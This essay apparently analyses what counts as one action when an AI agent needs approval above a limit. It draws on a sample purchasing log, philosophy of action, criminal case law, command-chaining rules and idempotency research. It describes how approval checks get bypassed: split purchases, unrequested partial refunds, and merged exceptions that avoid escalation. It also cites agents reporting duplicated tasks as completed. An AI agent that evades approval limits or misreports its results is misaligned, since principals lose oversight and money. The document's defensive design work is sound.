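# What counts as one action when an AI agent must ask for approval

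## Approval limits and the unit they measure

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other systems to reach a goal someone has given it. It may buy supplies, change a company's files or answer its customers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents, which act on decisions the model makes as it runs, from chatbots, which produce text. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to an outside system, such as a payment, a file write or a message. Under the Model Context Protocol, a leading standard for connecting language models to outside systems, the model picks and invokes the tools, and the draft specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

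The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, and who gives or refuses approval. A principal who wants to review some of the agent's actions but not all of them can set an approval limit, which is the size above which an action needs approval before the agent takes it. Stopping to ask for approval is called an escalation. The limit is usually a sum of money, but it could also be the number of records the agent deletes or the number of people it writes to.

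Asking for approval of every action wears people out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, most of them for each command or call. One request to reorganize the code that logs users in can set off dozens of prompts. South describes a marketing analyst whose one-line instruction to reallocate an advertising budget turns into hundreds of calls within seconds. Anyone who had to approve each call would soon do it by reflex.

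OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 so that its agents could pay for things. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security check for every purchase, which amounts to an approval limit of zero. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that the company expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead.

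Such limits are much older than AI. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, traces them to company policies that give each role a spending ceiling, and to public procurement, where a 1994 US law let officials buy without competitive quotes below $2,500, a figure that has since risen to $15,000. Rijo divides a threshold into a measure, a limit and an escalation path, which covers who receives the request, how that person proves their identity and what happens if nobody answers. In an example from the documentation of an open protocol for buying advertising, an agent with authority for $20,000 per transaction proposes a $25,000 television buy. The system flags the excess, and a person reviews the buy and approves it with a condition. The system catches the excess because the agent proposed a single buy. If the agent had proposed two buys of $12,500 for the same airtime, each would have passed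 the per-transaction limit.

The number in an approval limit means little without a unit, which is whatever the system counts as one action when it compares the action's size with the limit. "Ask me before you spend more than $1,000" could refer to one payment, a day's payments, all payments to one seller, or the whole cost of a project.

### Steps that pass, a total that fails

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the simplest clear examples. A company lets an agent buy office supplies under two rules: any purchase above $100 needs approval, and spending may not exceed $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but together they total $270 and break the daily rule. A check that looks at one purchase at a time will miss this, however accurate it is, because the violation depends on the total.

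Kurady and colleagues define the general failure by three conditions: the system checks each step only against a rule for that step, each step works correctly under its rule, and the sequence breaks a rule that applies to the whole sequence. No component has a bug, but the system lacks a running total, the stored sum of earlier actions in a group, against which to check the next action. In the supplies example, the running total is $180 before the third purchase, and another $90 would bring it to $270, above the $250 limit.

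The timing of the comparison also matters. In another of their examples, an insurer's policy sends any account with more than $250,000 of losses over the past five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes the check and is processed automatically. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, but the check does not run again, and the insurer issues a quote on an account with $285,000 of losses. The check measured the right quantity, but it ran before all the losses had been counted. Card payments can also grow after they are checked. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the payment company's documentation for businesses that issue cards, warns that tips and fees posted later can push a card over its limit.

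These examples are invented, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on an experiment. They are easy cases in one respect, because the company buying supplies had already decided that a day's spending was worth limiting and only failed to check the total. A principal who has given a single number without saying what it applies to is in a worse position.

### The purchasing log

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells a purchasing agent to ask before any action above $1,000. The agent makes eight calls over eight days.

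| Call | When | Purchase | Seller | Amount | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00 | Monitors | North | $880 | Facilities | Office fit-out |
| 2 | Mon 09:20 | Desks | South | $760 | Facilities | Office fit-out |
| 3 | Mon 14:00 | Printer paper | North | $140 | Supplies | Restock |
| 4 | Tue 10:00 | Chairs | East (same owner as South) | $690 | Facilities | Office fit-out |
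| 5 | Wed 11:00 | Conference ticket | West | $650 | Travel | Conference |
| 6 | Thu 09:00 | Plumber | Brook | $300 | Facilities | Repair |
| 7 | Next Mon 10:00 | Software subscription | Cloud | $95 a month for 12 months | IT | Software |
| 8 | Next Mon 10:05 | The same subscription, sent again after a timeout | Cloud | $95 a month for 12 months | IT | Software |

Call 7 charges $95 immediately and commits the firm to eleven more payments of $95. Call 8 is a retry, which the agent sent because it got no answer to the first request.

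Suppose the owner wants to be asked only about the office fit-out and the subscription, and is content to leave the paper, the ticket and the plumber to the agent. The fit-out consists of calls 1, 2 and 4 and costs $880 + $760 + $690 = $2,330. The subscription costs 12 × $95 = $1,140. Each is above $1,000, and each is an undertaking, a set of steps that the principal would regard as one thing to decide on.

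The simplest reading of the instruction compares the charge in each call with $1,000. On that reading the agent never asks the owner for approval, because the largest single charge in the log is $880 for monitors and the subscription appears as $95. By Thursday the agent has spent $3,420, and on the following Monday it signs the firm up for a year of software, possibly twice.

Lowering the limit only partly helps. At $680, the agent would stop only for the monitors, the desks and the chairs. But it would ask about each item separately, so the owner would never see a request to approve the whole $2,330 project, and approving $880 of monitors does not amount to approving the project. The $95 subscription would still go through. Catching it would require a limit below $95, at which point all eight calls would need approval and the agent would save the owner little work.

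### Four choices in a grouping rule

A grouping rule determines which tool calls count together as one unit. It must specify the quantity to add up, the feature that calls must share to be grouped (the linking criterion), the period over which they are grouped, and the limit.

Let *q* be the quantity in the next call, *R* the running total of the calls already in its group, and *L* the limit. The agent escalates when *R* + *q* > *L*. A limit on single calls is the special case in which *R* is always zero. If instead the rule puts the monitors and the desks in one group, *R* is $880 when the desks come up, and $880 + $760 = $1,640 is enough to stop the agent before it buys the desks. But it has already bought the monitors. Any running total has this weakness, because the agent asks for approval partway through the task.

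The quantity a rule measures can matter as much as how it groups actions. The simplest reading counts money charged. If the rule counts money committed instead, call 7 counts as $1,140 and triggers an escalation without any grouping. The change makes no difference to the fit-out, because the firm pays for each part in full at the time.

The linking criterion is where most of the difficulty lies. There are five main candidates:

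- **Time:** the calls fall close together, for instance on the same day.
- **Purpose:** the calls serve the same goal, as the desks and chairs both serve the fit-out.
- **Counterparty:** the calls deal with the same outside party, such as a seller or a recipient.
- **Resource:** the calls draw on or change the same thing, such as a budget, an account or a file.
- **Effect:** the calls together produce one result, whatever their individual sizes.

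Every running total in this scheme needs a period, because it has to start and end at some point. Time can also be the linking criterion, but only when calls are counted together solely because they fall within the same period.

Existing products build rules out of these parts. A Stripe spending limit consists of an amount, an interval and, optionally, a list of merchant categories. A company can cap an employee's spending at $40 a week in fast-food restaurants on one card, or at $3,000 a month across all of that employee's cards. The interval can also be a single authorization, which makes the rule a limit on each call. These are spending caps rather than approval limits in the strict sense, because Stripe declines a purchase over the limit without asking anyone, but they involve the same choices. MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, written for a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can use, does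 include an approval step. The wallet software adds up everything that leaves within a rolling 24 hours and requests approval when the next transaction would take the total over the limit. Because the unit is a day's outflow, a transaction of any size can trigger a request.

A running total is also only useful if it is up to date. Stripe mentions a delay of up to 30 seconds between a payment and its appearance in the total. That delay hardly matters for a person with a card, but South's advertising agent, which makes hundreds of calls in a few seconds, could finish before the total is updated.

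### Gaps and needless escalations

A grouping rule can fail in two ways. It can leave a gap, letting an undertaking above the limit through without escalation. It can also cause a needless escalation by adding together steps that do not belong to one undertaking above the limit.

The limit on single calls misses two cases in the purchasing log, the fit-out and the subscription. It produces no needless escalations because it never adds amounts together. A rule that grouped the printer paper, the conference ticket and the plumber would make the opposite error. They sum to $1,090, so the agent would stop the plumber's payment on Thursday and ask the owner to approve a total for purchases the owner has never thought of together.

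Both definitions depend on what the principal would regard as one decision. This is stipulated in the log, so anyone can check whether a rule is right or wrong, but a real agent has no stipulated answer to check against.

A gap exists whether the agent splits an undertaking deliberately to stay under the limit or as a by-product of ordinary planning. Kurady and colleagues concentrate on the second case. The fit-out is also an example of it, because monitors and desks come from different shops and any sensible buyer would order them separately.

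*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in a test of a customer-support agent. The agent was authorized to refund up to $500 per call and received a request for more, which it should have escalated. In a comparison setup with no limit built into the refund tool, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When SKILDER, the system under test, enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through. But in nine of 60 trials, the agent issued a partial refund within the limit that the customer had not agreed to accept. The money refunded stayed under $500, so this was not strictly a split payment. However, the customer's request exceeded the limit and should have gone to a human, and a limit on each refund applies to the amount refunded, not the amount requested. The paper suggests adding a rule to block partial refunds without the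 customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorization.

Needless escalations can do more harm than the interruption itself. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts with browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users click through unread. An owner who has just approved a meaningless $1,090 is a little less likely to read the next prompt, which may be the one about the fit-out. Closing gaps simply by adding more calls together is therefore risky, because wider groups also tend to include more unrelated calls.

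## How philosophers and criminal courts count actions

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how many actions a person performs when one movement has several results. Criminal courts have had to count actions for much longer, because each offence carries its own penalty. Both have worked out what the count depends on, but the courts' method applies better to approval limits for AI agents.

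### One movement, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe opened the modern debate in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down, which operates the pump, which refills a house's water supply. The water is poisoned, as he knows, so he also poisons the people inside. Anscombe concluded that he performs one action, not four, because in the circumstances moving his arm is operating the pump, and operating the pump is poisoning the household.

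In Anscombe's account, as Pfeifer explains in *Actions and Other Events* (1989), each description of what the man is doing takes in wider circumstances than the one before and describes the means to the next. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say he is operating the pump, and if they ask why he is doing that, he can say he is refilling the tank. Anscombe thought we could equally well credit him with four intentions or with one, the last in the series.

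Donald Davidson held the same view in 1963. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions, intentional under the first three and unintentional under the last. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the feature of language that lets us stretch the description of what someone did to include its consequences, or squeeze it back to the original movement. Davidson held that stretching the description never adds an action, because all we ever do is move our bodies and "the rest is up to nature".

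Davidson also proposed a test for whether two descriptions pick out the same event. They do if and only if the events they describe have all the same causes and effects. Causes and effects are themselves events, so anyone applying the test must already be able to tell one event from another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* says the definition has an "air of circularity" but is not formally circular. By 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson was among those who identify events by where and when they happen.

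Alvin Goldman, by contrast, defined an action in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) as a person's having a certain property, such as flipping a switch, at a certain time. Two actions are the same only if the person, the property and the time are the same. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since a person can flip a switch when the bulb is dead. So they are different actions, and the man at the pump performs at least four.

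One of Goldman's arguments relies on the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. If the two were a single action, it is hard to see how the relation could run in only one direction. Another argument uses Davidson's own test. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of University of Notre Dame seminar notes, gives the example of John playing the piano, which wakes Smith and sends Jones to sleep. John's playing caused Smith to wake, but it seems false that his putting Jones to sleep did. If so, the playing and the putting to sleep have different effects and, by that test, cannot be one event.

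One objection to Goldman's view is that it counts too many actions. On his view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs three pumpings, because he has the properties of pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling. Anscombe complained that this was like treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two people.

Davidson's view has its own difficulty with the time of a killing. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. If the killing is the same action as the shooting, then Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died. Defenders reply that only the wording is odd. It also sounds wrong to say that a man married his widow, but it is true because the woman he married later became his widow.

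Irving Thalberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson looked for a position in between. Ulatowski (2008) summarizes it in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* as the view that some actions are sequences of causally connected events that include a bodily movement and some of its effects. The killing then starts when Donald moves his finger and ends when Alvin dies, and the shooting is an early part of it. This puts the end of the killing in the right place, but it also means that the killing was still going on at six in the evening, when Donald may have been doing something unrelated.

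Carl Ginet, another philosopher of action, thought the whole dispute was verbal and that no other important question about action depended on it. It still matters a little for approval limits, because the accordion effect means the same call can look small under one description and large under another, as the subscription in the purchasing log does.

### Several movements, one larger action

In all of these cases a person moves once and the philosophers argue about the descriptions. This is the problem of redescription. Approval limits mostly raise a different problem, combination, which is whether several separate movements make up one larger action. If an agent orders monitors, then desks, then chairs, its owner wants to know whether the three orders belong together. Davidson would count three actions and Goldman perhaps dozens, but neither count settles that question.

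The main texts are about redescription. According to the University of Notre Dame notes, much of the discussion concerns acts that happen at the same time through the same bodily movement. In Goldman's theory, such acts are related by "generation", which he drew as a tree with the movement at the bottom and the things done by means of it further up. But he required that neither of two acts related this way be done later than the other, so generation cannot connect two orders placed twenty minutes apart. Davidson's typical examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are brief, uninterrupted and already finished.

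Some philosophers do explain how smaller actions combine into a larger one. Michael Thompson describes a person who pushes a stone from one place to another. If she pushed it the whole way intentionally, then she also pushed it halfway intentionally, and a quarter of the way, and so on. Her action has smaller intentional actions as parts. Douglas Lavin and others have pointed out that the argument works for any action that takes time, as nearly all do. Someone making an omelet checks the ingredients, goes out for milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. Thompson and several others treat these as phases of one activity because she does them all for the same end, even if she does other things in between.

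That answers the problem of combination and supports purpose as a linking criterion. It is less help in choosing the unit for a limit, because it gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another. Every part of an action has smaller parts. In the other direction, making the omelet may be part of giving a brunch, which may be part of entertaining a guest for the weekend. Similarly, buying a desk is part of fitting out an office, which is part of running the firm. A rule that always took the largest whole would compare everything the agent had ever bought with the $1,000 limit.

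Ginet also allowed for "aggregate" actions, made up of smaller ones. Ulatowski tested this account with the example of a woman named Simpson, who cooks dinner on Monday and attends a conference two weeks later. Neither is a means to the other and they serve no common end, so they shouldn't add up to one action, but Ulatowski argues that Ginet's account may combine them anyway. Excluding actions scattered in time would not fix the account. If Simpson remembers a meeting halfway through cooking and rushes out, the cooking and the rushing out are close together but still unrelated. An approval rule that grouped them would cause a needless escalation.

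Michael Bratman's work on planning is closer to what a principal needs. Bratman argues that intentions serve partly to settle questions. A person with one vacation a year who is torn between Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach stops deliberating once she forms the intention to go to Daytona Beach. She still has to book a hotel and decide how long to stay, but these steps fill in the details of something she has already settled. On this view, one decision can cover many actions. For approval purposes, an undertaking has the same structure, except that the decision that counts is the principal's, while the agent carries out the actions. An order for desks may follow directly from the agent's plan but still belong to a project the owner has never agreed to.

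### How people count when someone asks them

Anscombe, Davidson and Goldman all meant to capture the ordinary idea of an action, but relied on their own sense of what people would say. Ulatowski put the question to 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University in Utah, and randomly assigned each student one of two versions of the pump story.

In both versions, Smith's job is to pump water into a house's cistern. In the first, the occupants are healthy, and Jones tells Smith that someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. Smith answers that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. The occupants drink the water and die. In the second, the occupants have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic. Smith gives the same answer, and they live. The students then said whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning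 (or saving) the occupants, or distinct from it.

When the occupants died, 61% said that operating the pump and poisoning them were the same thing. When they lived, only 13% said that operating the pump and saving them were the same thing. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 17.6, p < .001). Smith's movements and stated motive are the same in both stories, which differ only in whether the result is good or bad. Ulatowski concluded, both there and in a 2012 journal article, that no single account of how to count actions fits people's judgments in every case.

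The design was modeled on Joshua Knobe's finding that people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful, and the two results may have the same explanation. Students who blamed Smith for the deaths may have said "the same thing" to refuse him an excuse, without any view on how many actions he performed. The experiment also covers only one pair of stories and one group of students, who judged redescriptions of an action rather than whether several separate steps made up one action.

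Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about asking principals after the fact. Suppose a firm tries to decide what counts as one action by showing managers past sequences of agent actions and asking which ones were "really one action". If the managers think as the students did, they may group together the steps that ended badly and separate the ones that ended well. Asking before anyone knows the outcome would be safer.

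### How courts count offences

Courts must decide how many actions a defendant performed, because the sentence depends on the count. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley noticed this connection in a newspaper report, which Pfeifer quotes, about a New Jersey woman who had shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the last two could be distinct crimes if they were not distinct actions.

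American lawyers use the term "unit of prosecution" for what counts as one offence under a statute. One of the leading cases is English and much older than the term. The *Sunday Observance Act 1677* made it an offence for tradesmen to do their ordinary work on a Sunday, with a penalty of five shillings. A justice of the peace named Durden convicted a baker named Crepps four times for selling loaves on the same Sunday, and had officers collect four penalties. Crepps sued. In *Crepps v. Durden* (1777), Lord Mansfield held that only the first conviction could stand.

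The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Mansfield's opinion at length in *In Re Snow* (1887). Mansfield observed that nothing in the Act suggested that each stitch a tailor sews on a Sunday is a separate offence. He reasoned that Parliament wanted to punish a man for carrying on his trade that day, which he does once, however many loaves he sells. He added that the case did not depend on how many hours apart the bakings were.

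*In re Snow* concerned an 1882 law that barred a man from living with more than one woman as their husband, with a penalty of up to six months in prison and a $300 fine. Prosecutors in Utah charged Lorenzo Snow with three offences, for 1883, 1884 and the first eleven months of 1885. The same grand jury had heard the same sixteen witnesses about all three periods at once, and the household had not changed. The U.S. Supreme Court called the division "wholly arbitrary". It pointed out that prosecutors could, on the same principle, have charged each of the 35 months separately, for up to 17½ years in prison and $10,500 in fines, or each week, for more than seventy years. Snow had committed only one offence, because the law punished a continuing way of living.

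By contrast, in *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court counted two morphine sales as two offences, though they look at least as closely connected as Crepps's loaves. Blockburger sold ten grains to a buyer, who paid for more shortly after the delivery and received another eight grains the next day. Congress had penalized each unlawful sale rather than the business of selling, and the second sale was a new bargain. The Court adopted a test from a criminal law treatise, under which each act is punishable separately if the law prohibits the individual acts, but there can be only one penalty if it prohibits the course of action they make up.

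The same judgment also dealt with redescription, and its result fits Goldman's view. The second sale broke two provisions, one requiring the original stamped package and the other a written order from the buyer. The Court held that this one sale was two offences, because each provision required proof of a fact that the other did not. Blockburger therefore had three convictions for two sales, with five years in prison for each conviction.

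Courts sometimes count offences by asking what a prohibition is for. *Crepps* fits this description well, and so does a mail-robbery case cited in *Blockburger*, in which the Court counted every slashed mail bag as an offence because Congress had meant to protect each bag. But purpose did not settle the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955). Bell had driven two women across state lines on one trip, in violation of the Mann Act, which forbade transporting "any woman or girl" for prostitution. The trial court gave him two consecutive sentences of two and a half years. Three dissenting justices would have upheld them, because they thought Congress had acted to protect each woman and doubted that it meant to go easier on people who transported women by the busload. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, found no clear answer in the text or in the statute as a whole. Congress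 could have made the transport of each woman a separate offence, but it had not said so. The majority held that Bell had committed one offence, because a court should choose the more lenient reading when it is unclear what counts as a single offence.

A shared purpose doesn't always merge offences either. In *Gore v. United States* (1958), one narcotics sale broke three laws, all meant to stop sales for non-medical use. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld three offences because Congress had passed the laws at different times and attached a separate punishment to each. So purpose is evidence, sometimes the best there is, of what the legislature decided to treat as one wrong. The judges in these cases did not count offences by examining the movements alone. Two acts a day apart can be two offences if the legislature prohibited each act, or one if it prohibited the activity as a whole.

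### What the principal wants to decide

The courts' default for doubtful cases does not transfer to approval limits. Snow's prosecutors split his conduct to multiply the penalty, so treating it as one offence helped him. An agent that splits a purchase into parts that each fall below an approval limit avoids scrutiny, so treating the parts as one action makes the limit stricter. Thefts under one plan are closer to the agent's case, because adding up the amounts makes the crime more serious. Frankfurter's reason for leniency, that nobody should suffer a harsher punishment because a statute is unclear, does not apply here, because the worst outcome of grouping too much is an unnecessary question to the owner.

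Judges work out the unit from what the legislature wanted to punish, and the designer of an approval limit can use the same method, working from what the principal wants to decide. In *Action Individuation*, Chauncey Maher (2011) defends something similar as a general theory of action. He argues that actions are distinguished by their normative role, meaning what licenses them and what they license in turn, rather than by where and when they happen or what they cause. For an agent under an approval limit, the license comes from the principal, and the unit is whatever the principal would want to permit or refuse with a single answer.

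Suppose the director of a charity tells an agent to check with her before emailing more than 500 people. The agent sends one appeal in four batches of 300, each to different donors. If she set the limit because a badly worded appeal could embarrass the charity, the unit is the whole appeal, which is going to 1,200 people, so the agent should have asked. If she was worried about pestering donors, she should count the messages each donor gets in a month, and the agent has sent each donor only one. The four calls are the same in both cases, so neither a theory of action nor a closer look at the calls would show which unit is right unless we also knew what she was worried about.

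The charity director's instruction is about as unclear as the Mann Act was in *Bell*. Frankfurter had to supply what he called "an undeclared will" because a court can't ask Congress what a statute meant. But whoever sets up the agent can ask the director which decisions she wants to make herself.

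## The single tool call, and when two calls are the same action

Most agent systems treat each tool call as one action, because a person can still stop the agent at that point. Software between the agent and the outside system receives the tool's name and arguments, such as a seller and an amount, and can hold the request until someone answers. It doesn't need access to the agent's plan. A few of the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed ask for approval of something larger than a single call. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code changes, and Copilot CLI can accept one approval for a whole session.

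A tool's designer decides how much fits into one call. If a payment service accepts lists, an agent can pay fifty suppliers $100 each in a single call. If it accepts only one payment at a time, the same job takes fifty calls. If any call over $1,000 needs approval, the $5,000 list needs it (provided the software adds up the list), but the fifty separate payments don't. One purchase may also take several calls: one to reserve the goods, one to give the delivery address and one to pay. Perhaps only the payment call includes an amount.

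The boundaries between actions are harder to find when an agent writes and runs its own code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans an agent's code for calls to sensitive tools before running it, and pauses for approval if it finds one. The scan can show that the code makes payments. But a payment call inside a loop appears only once in the code, however many times the loop runs, and the number of runs may depend on data the program hasn't read yet.

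### Compound commands

Coding agents often run into this because a single command line can chain several commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code splits such a chain and checks each part against the user's rules, which can allow a command, deny it or require a prompt. The chain runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. If any part matches a "deny" rule, the chain is blocked, and if any part matches an "ask" rule, the user gets a prompt, even if that part is inside a loop. For example, a user who wants to be asked before `git clean`, which deletes files, will also get a prompt for `cd /tmp && git clean -f`.

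Claude Code also splits a chain of commands when the user approves it and chooses not to be asked again. It saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Approving `git status && npm test` this way saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads and needs no approval.

OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes similar handling for simple chains of commands. Codex checks each command separately and applies the strictest result to the whole chain, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't let through `git add . && rm -rf /`, which would also try to delete every file on the system. If a script contains a loop, a variable or a wildcard, Codex instead checks the entire script as one invocation. A rule allowing `git add` would then not match, which is the cautious outcome, but a rule forbidding `rm` would not match either,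 so it wouldn't block an `rm` inside the script.

Taking the strictest result makes sense for rules about kinds of command, because one dangerous part makes the whole chain dangerous, but it doesn't work for amounts. If an agent chains three payments of $400, each is under a $1,000 limit, so the strictest result is still "allow" and $1,200 leaves the account. To enforce an approval limit, the software would have to split the chain and then add up the amounts.

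### Repeated calls that should count once

Sometimes two calls should count as one because the second only repeats the first. When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the service never received it, carried it out but lost the reply, or is still working on it. The usual remedy is for the sender to label the request with an idempotency key. If a service that supports these keys receives the same key twice, it carries out the request once and returns the original result the second time.

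In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email and similar work, most of which failed in a controlled way. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked what had happened before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

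Waiting before the check helps only if the delay is short. In one of Li's experiments, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, and software that waited five minutes before checking still allowed duplicates in 33% of episodes. Calls 7 and 8 in the purchasing log were also five minutes apart. The owner might not find out about a duplicate, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment.

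Keys worked much better: the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when Li changed the services so that every request could carry one. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. Li suggests that the software around the model should keep one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model makes up.

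Some evidence suggests that models shouldn't make this choice themselves. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

The software can instead compute the key from the request. Amazon Web Services recommends combining the workflow's ID, the type of task and the body of the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines the agent, the action's type and contents, and the time interval in which the agent made the request.

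Both recipes can go wrong. Suppose the agent orders printer paper and then, later in the same workflow, orders the same amount again because the office needs more. AWS's recipe gives both orders the same key, so the second is never placed. A time bucket would give them different keys if they were far enough apart, but it would also give a new key to a retry sent just after the bucket ended. You can't tell a retry from a second purchase of the same thing by looking at the contents of the request.

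### Tying the action to the approval

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) add the missing information by recording what the user approved. In their example, a user approves one $500 transfer, and the system gives the agent a single-use token that permits it. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. Because the first token has already been used, the system issues a new one, and the agent transfers a second $500 under the same approval, even though it used each token only once.

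Xu and colleagues therefore give each action an identity that doesn't depend on any token:

*action identity* = (user, canonical operation, arguments, target resource)

A canonical operation is a standard form of a request, so that different ways of writing the same request produce the same identity. Two separate purchases can also share an identity, though, so the system tracks something more specific, the authorization instance:

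*authorization instance* = (action identity, confirmation, budget)

The confirmation is the occasion on which the user said yes, and the budget is the number of times the agent may then perform the action. A second identical request for a paper order is a retry if the user confirmed one order with a budget of one, but a second purchase if the user confirmed two orders or gave one confirmation with a budget of two.

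The system processes each permitted use in three steps:

1. **Issue.** The system looks for an existing record of this action and confirmation. It creates one only if there is none, so asking again doesn't produce a new permit.
2. **Prepare.** Before the call goes out, the system marks the use as taken and gives it a fixed idempotency key. If several requests arrive at once, only one can take it.
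3. **Commit.** When the outside service returns a receipt with the same key, the system marks the use as complete.

If no receipt arrives, the use remains prepared, and any retry has to carry the original key.

Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, running each action three times with each of four kinds of uncertain outcome, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover to another agent or a restart. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where most calls return a clear answer. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. The three-step system issued no new tokens for these requests and prevented duplicate effects as long as the outside service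 honored the key.

All of this depends on recognizing equivalent requests. Xu and colleagues tested this on 648 pairs of calls, half of them equivalent and half with different effects. With canonical forms written for each tool, the system missed 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%, and merged none of the pairs with different effects.

Suppose the rule counts money committed. Call 7 in the purchasing log is then a $1,140 action, so the agent asks the owner first, and the owner approves one subscription. The system issues a record, prepares it with a key and sends the call, which times out. Call 8 has the same user, operation, terms and target, and it falls under the same approval. The system finds the existing record and resends the request with the original key. The owner is asked only once, and if Cloud honors keys, the firm gets one subscription. A system that treated call 8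 as a new action would needlessly ask the owner to approve another $1,140, and an owner who approved it by reflex could end up with two subscriptions.

If Cloud ignores keys, calls 7 and 8 still count as one action for approval, but they may have created two subscriptions. The firm would then owe $2,280, and a running total that counted the pair once would be $1,140 short. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends recording any request whose outcome is unknown and keeping its share of the limit reserved until the service confirms what happened.

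Xu and colleagues' method also needs a confirmation, and calls below the approval limit don't have one. Nobody individually approved the $140 order of printer paper, so if it timed out, the system would again have to guess from the contents and timing whether a second call was a retry.

A harder problem is that an agent may not retry the same request. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout an agent may make a new plan that changes the arguments, splits the request or switches to another tool. For instance, it might buy the same software from a reseller. Canonical forms don't help here, because this is a different request to a different company, though it has the same purpose as call 7. Under Xu and colleagues' system, a $1,140 order from the reseller would not match the approved record, so the agent would have to ask again and the owner would have a chance to notice. But a six-month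 plan for $570 would be below the limit and go through without a question, even though the original subscription might already be active.

### When merging hides a total

Counting two items as one always lowers the total, so a system that merges too readily will let through some cases that need review. Kurady and colleagues give an example from commercial insurance. The insurer's policy is to escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. The first component finds four: an expired certificate, a mismatch in the property's locations, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in the floor area. The next component treats the two locations as the same property, which leaves three exceptions. Another matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate, which leaves two. A third dismisses the floor-area discrepancy as too small to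 matter. Only one exception remains at the final check, so the application isn't escalated.

Kurady and colleagues call this "authority creep", because the components had permission to tidy the data but together decided whether a person would see the case. They distinguish correcting an error, such as deleting a duplicate database row that a retry created, from making a judgment call that another reasonable reviewer might make differently. If the location mismatch and the past loss in their example were both simple errors, the true count was two and the insurer was right not to escalate. The process broke the policy only if at least two of the three removals were judgment calls.

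The same thing can happen with purchases. Suppose the agent orders $690 of chairs on Tuesday and the same chairs again on Wednesday for a second room. If the system mistakes the second order for a retry, it records $690 instead of $1,380 and never asks the owner for approval.

To prevent this, Kurady and colleagues would have the final check recount from the original records instead of using a figure that earlier steps have reduced. That works only if those steps mark removed items instead of deleting them. It also works less well for judgment calls, because a second language model may reason like the first and make the same mistake. For an approval limit, it would be safer to keep both orders in the running total until there is better evidence than resemblance that they are duplicates, such as a shared key or the seller's confirmation that it received only one order.

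### How many calls one approval covers

Once the principal says yes, the system also has to determine which calls that answer covers. The narrowest unit is the exact call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the tool's name and all its arguments when it asks for approval, then resumes that saved call, so the call can't change in between.

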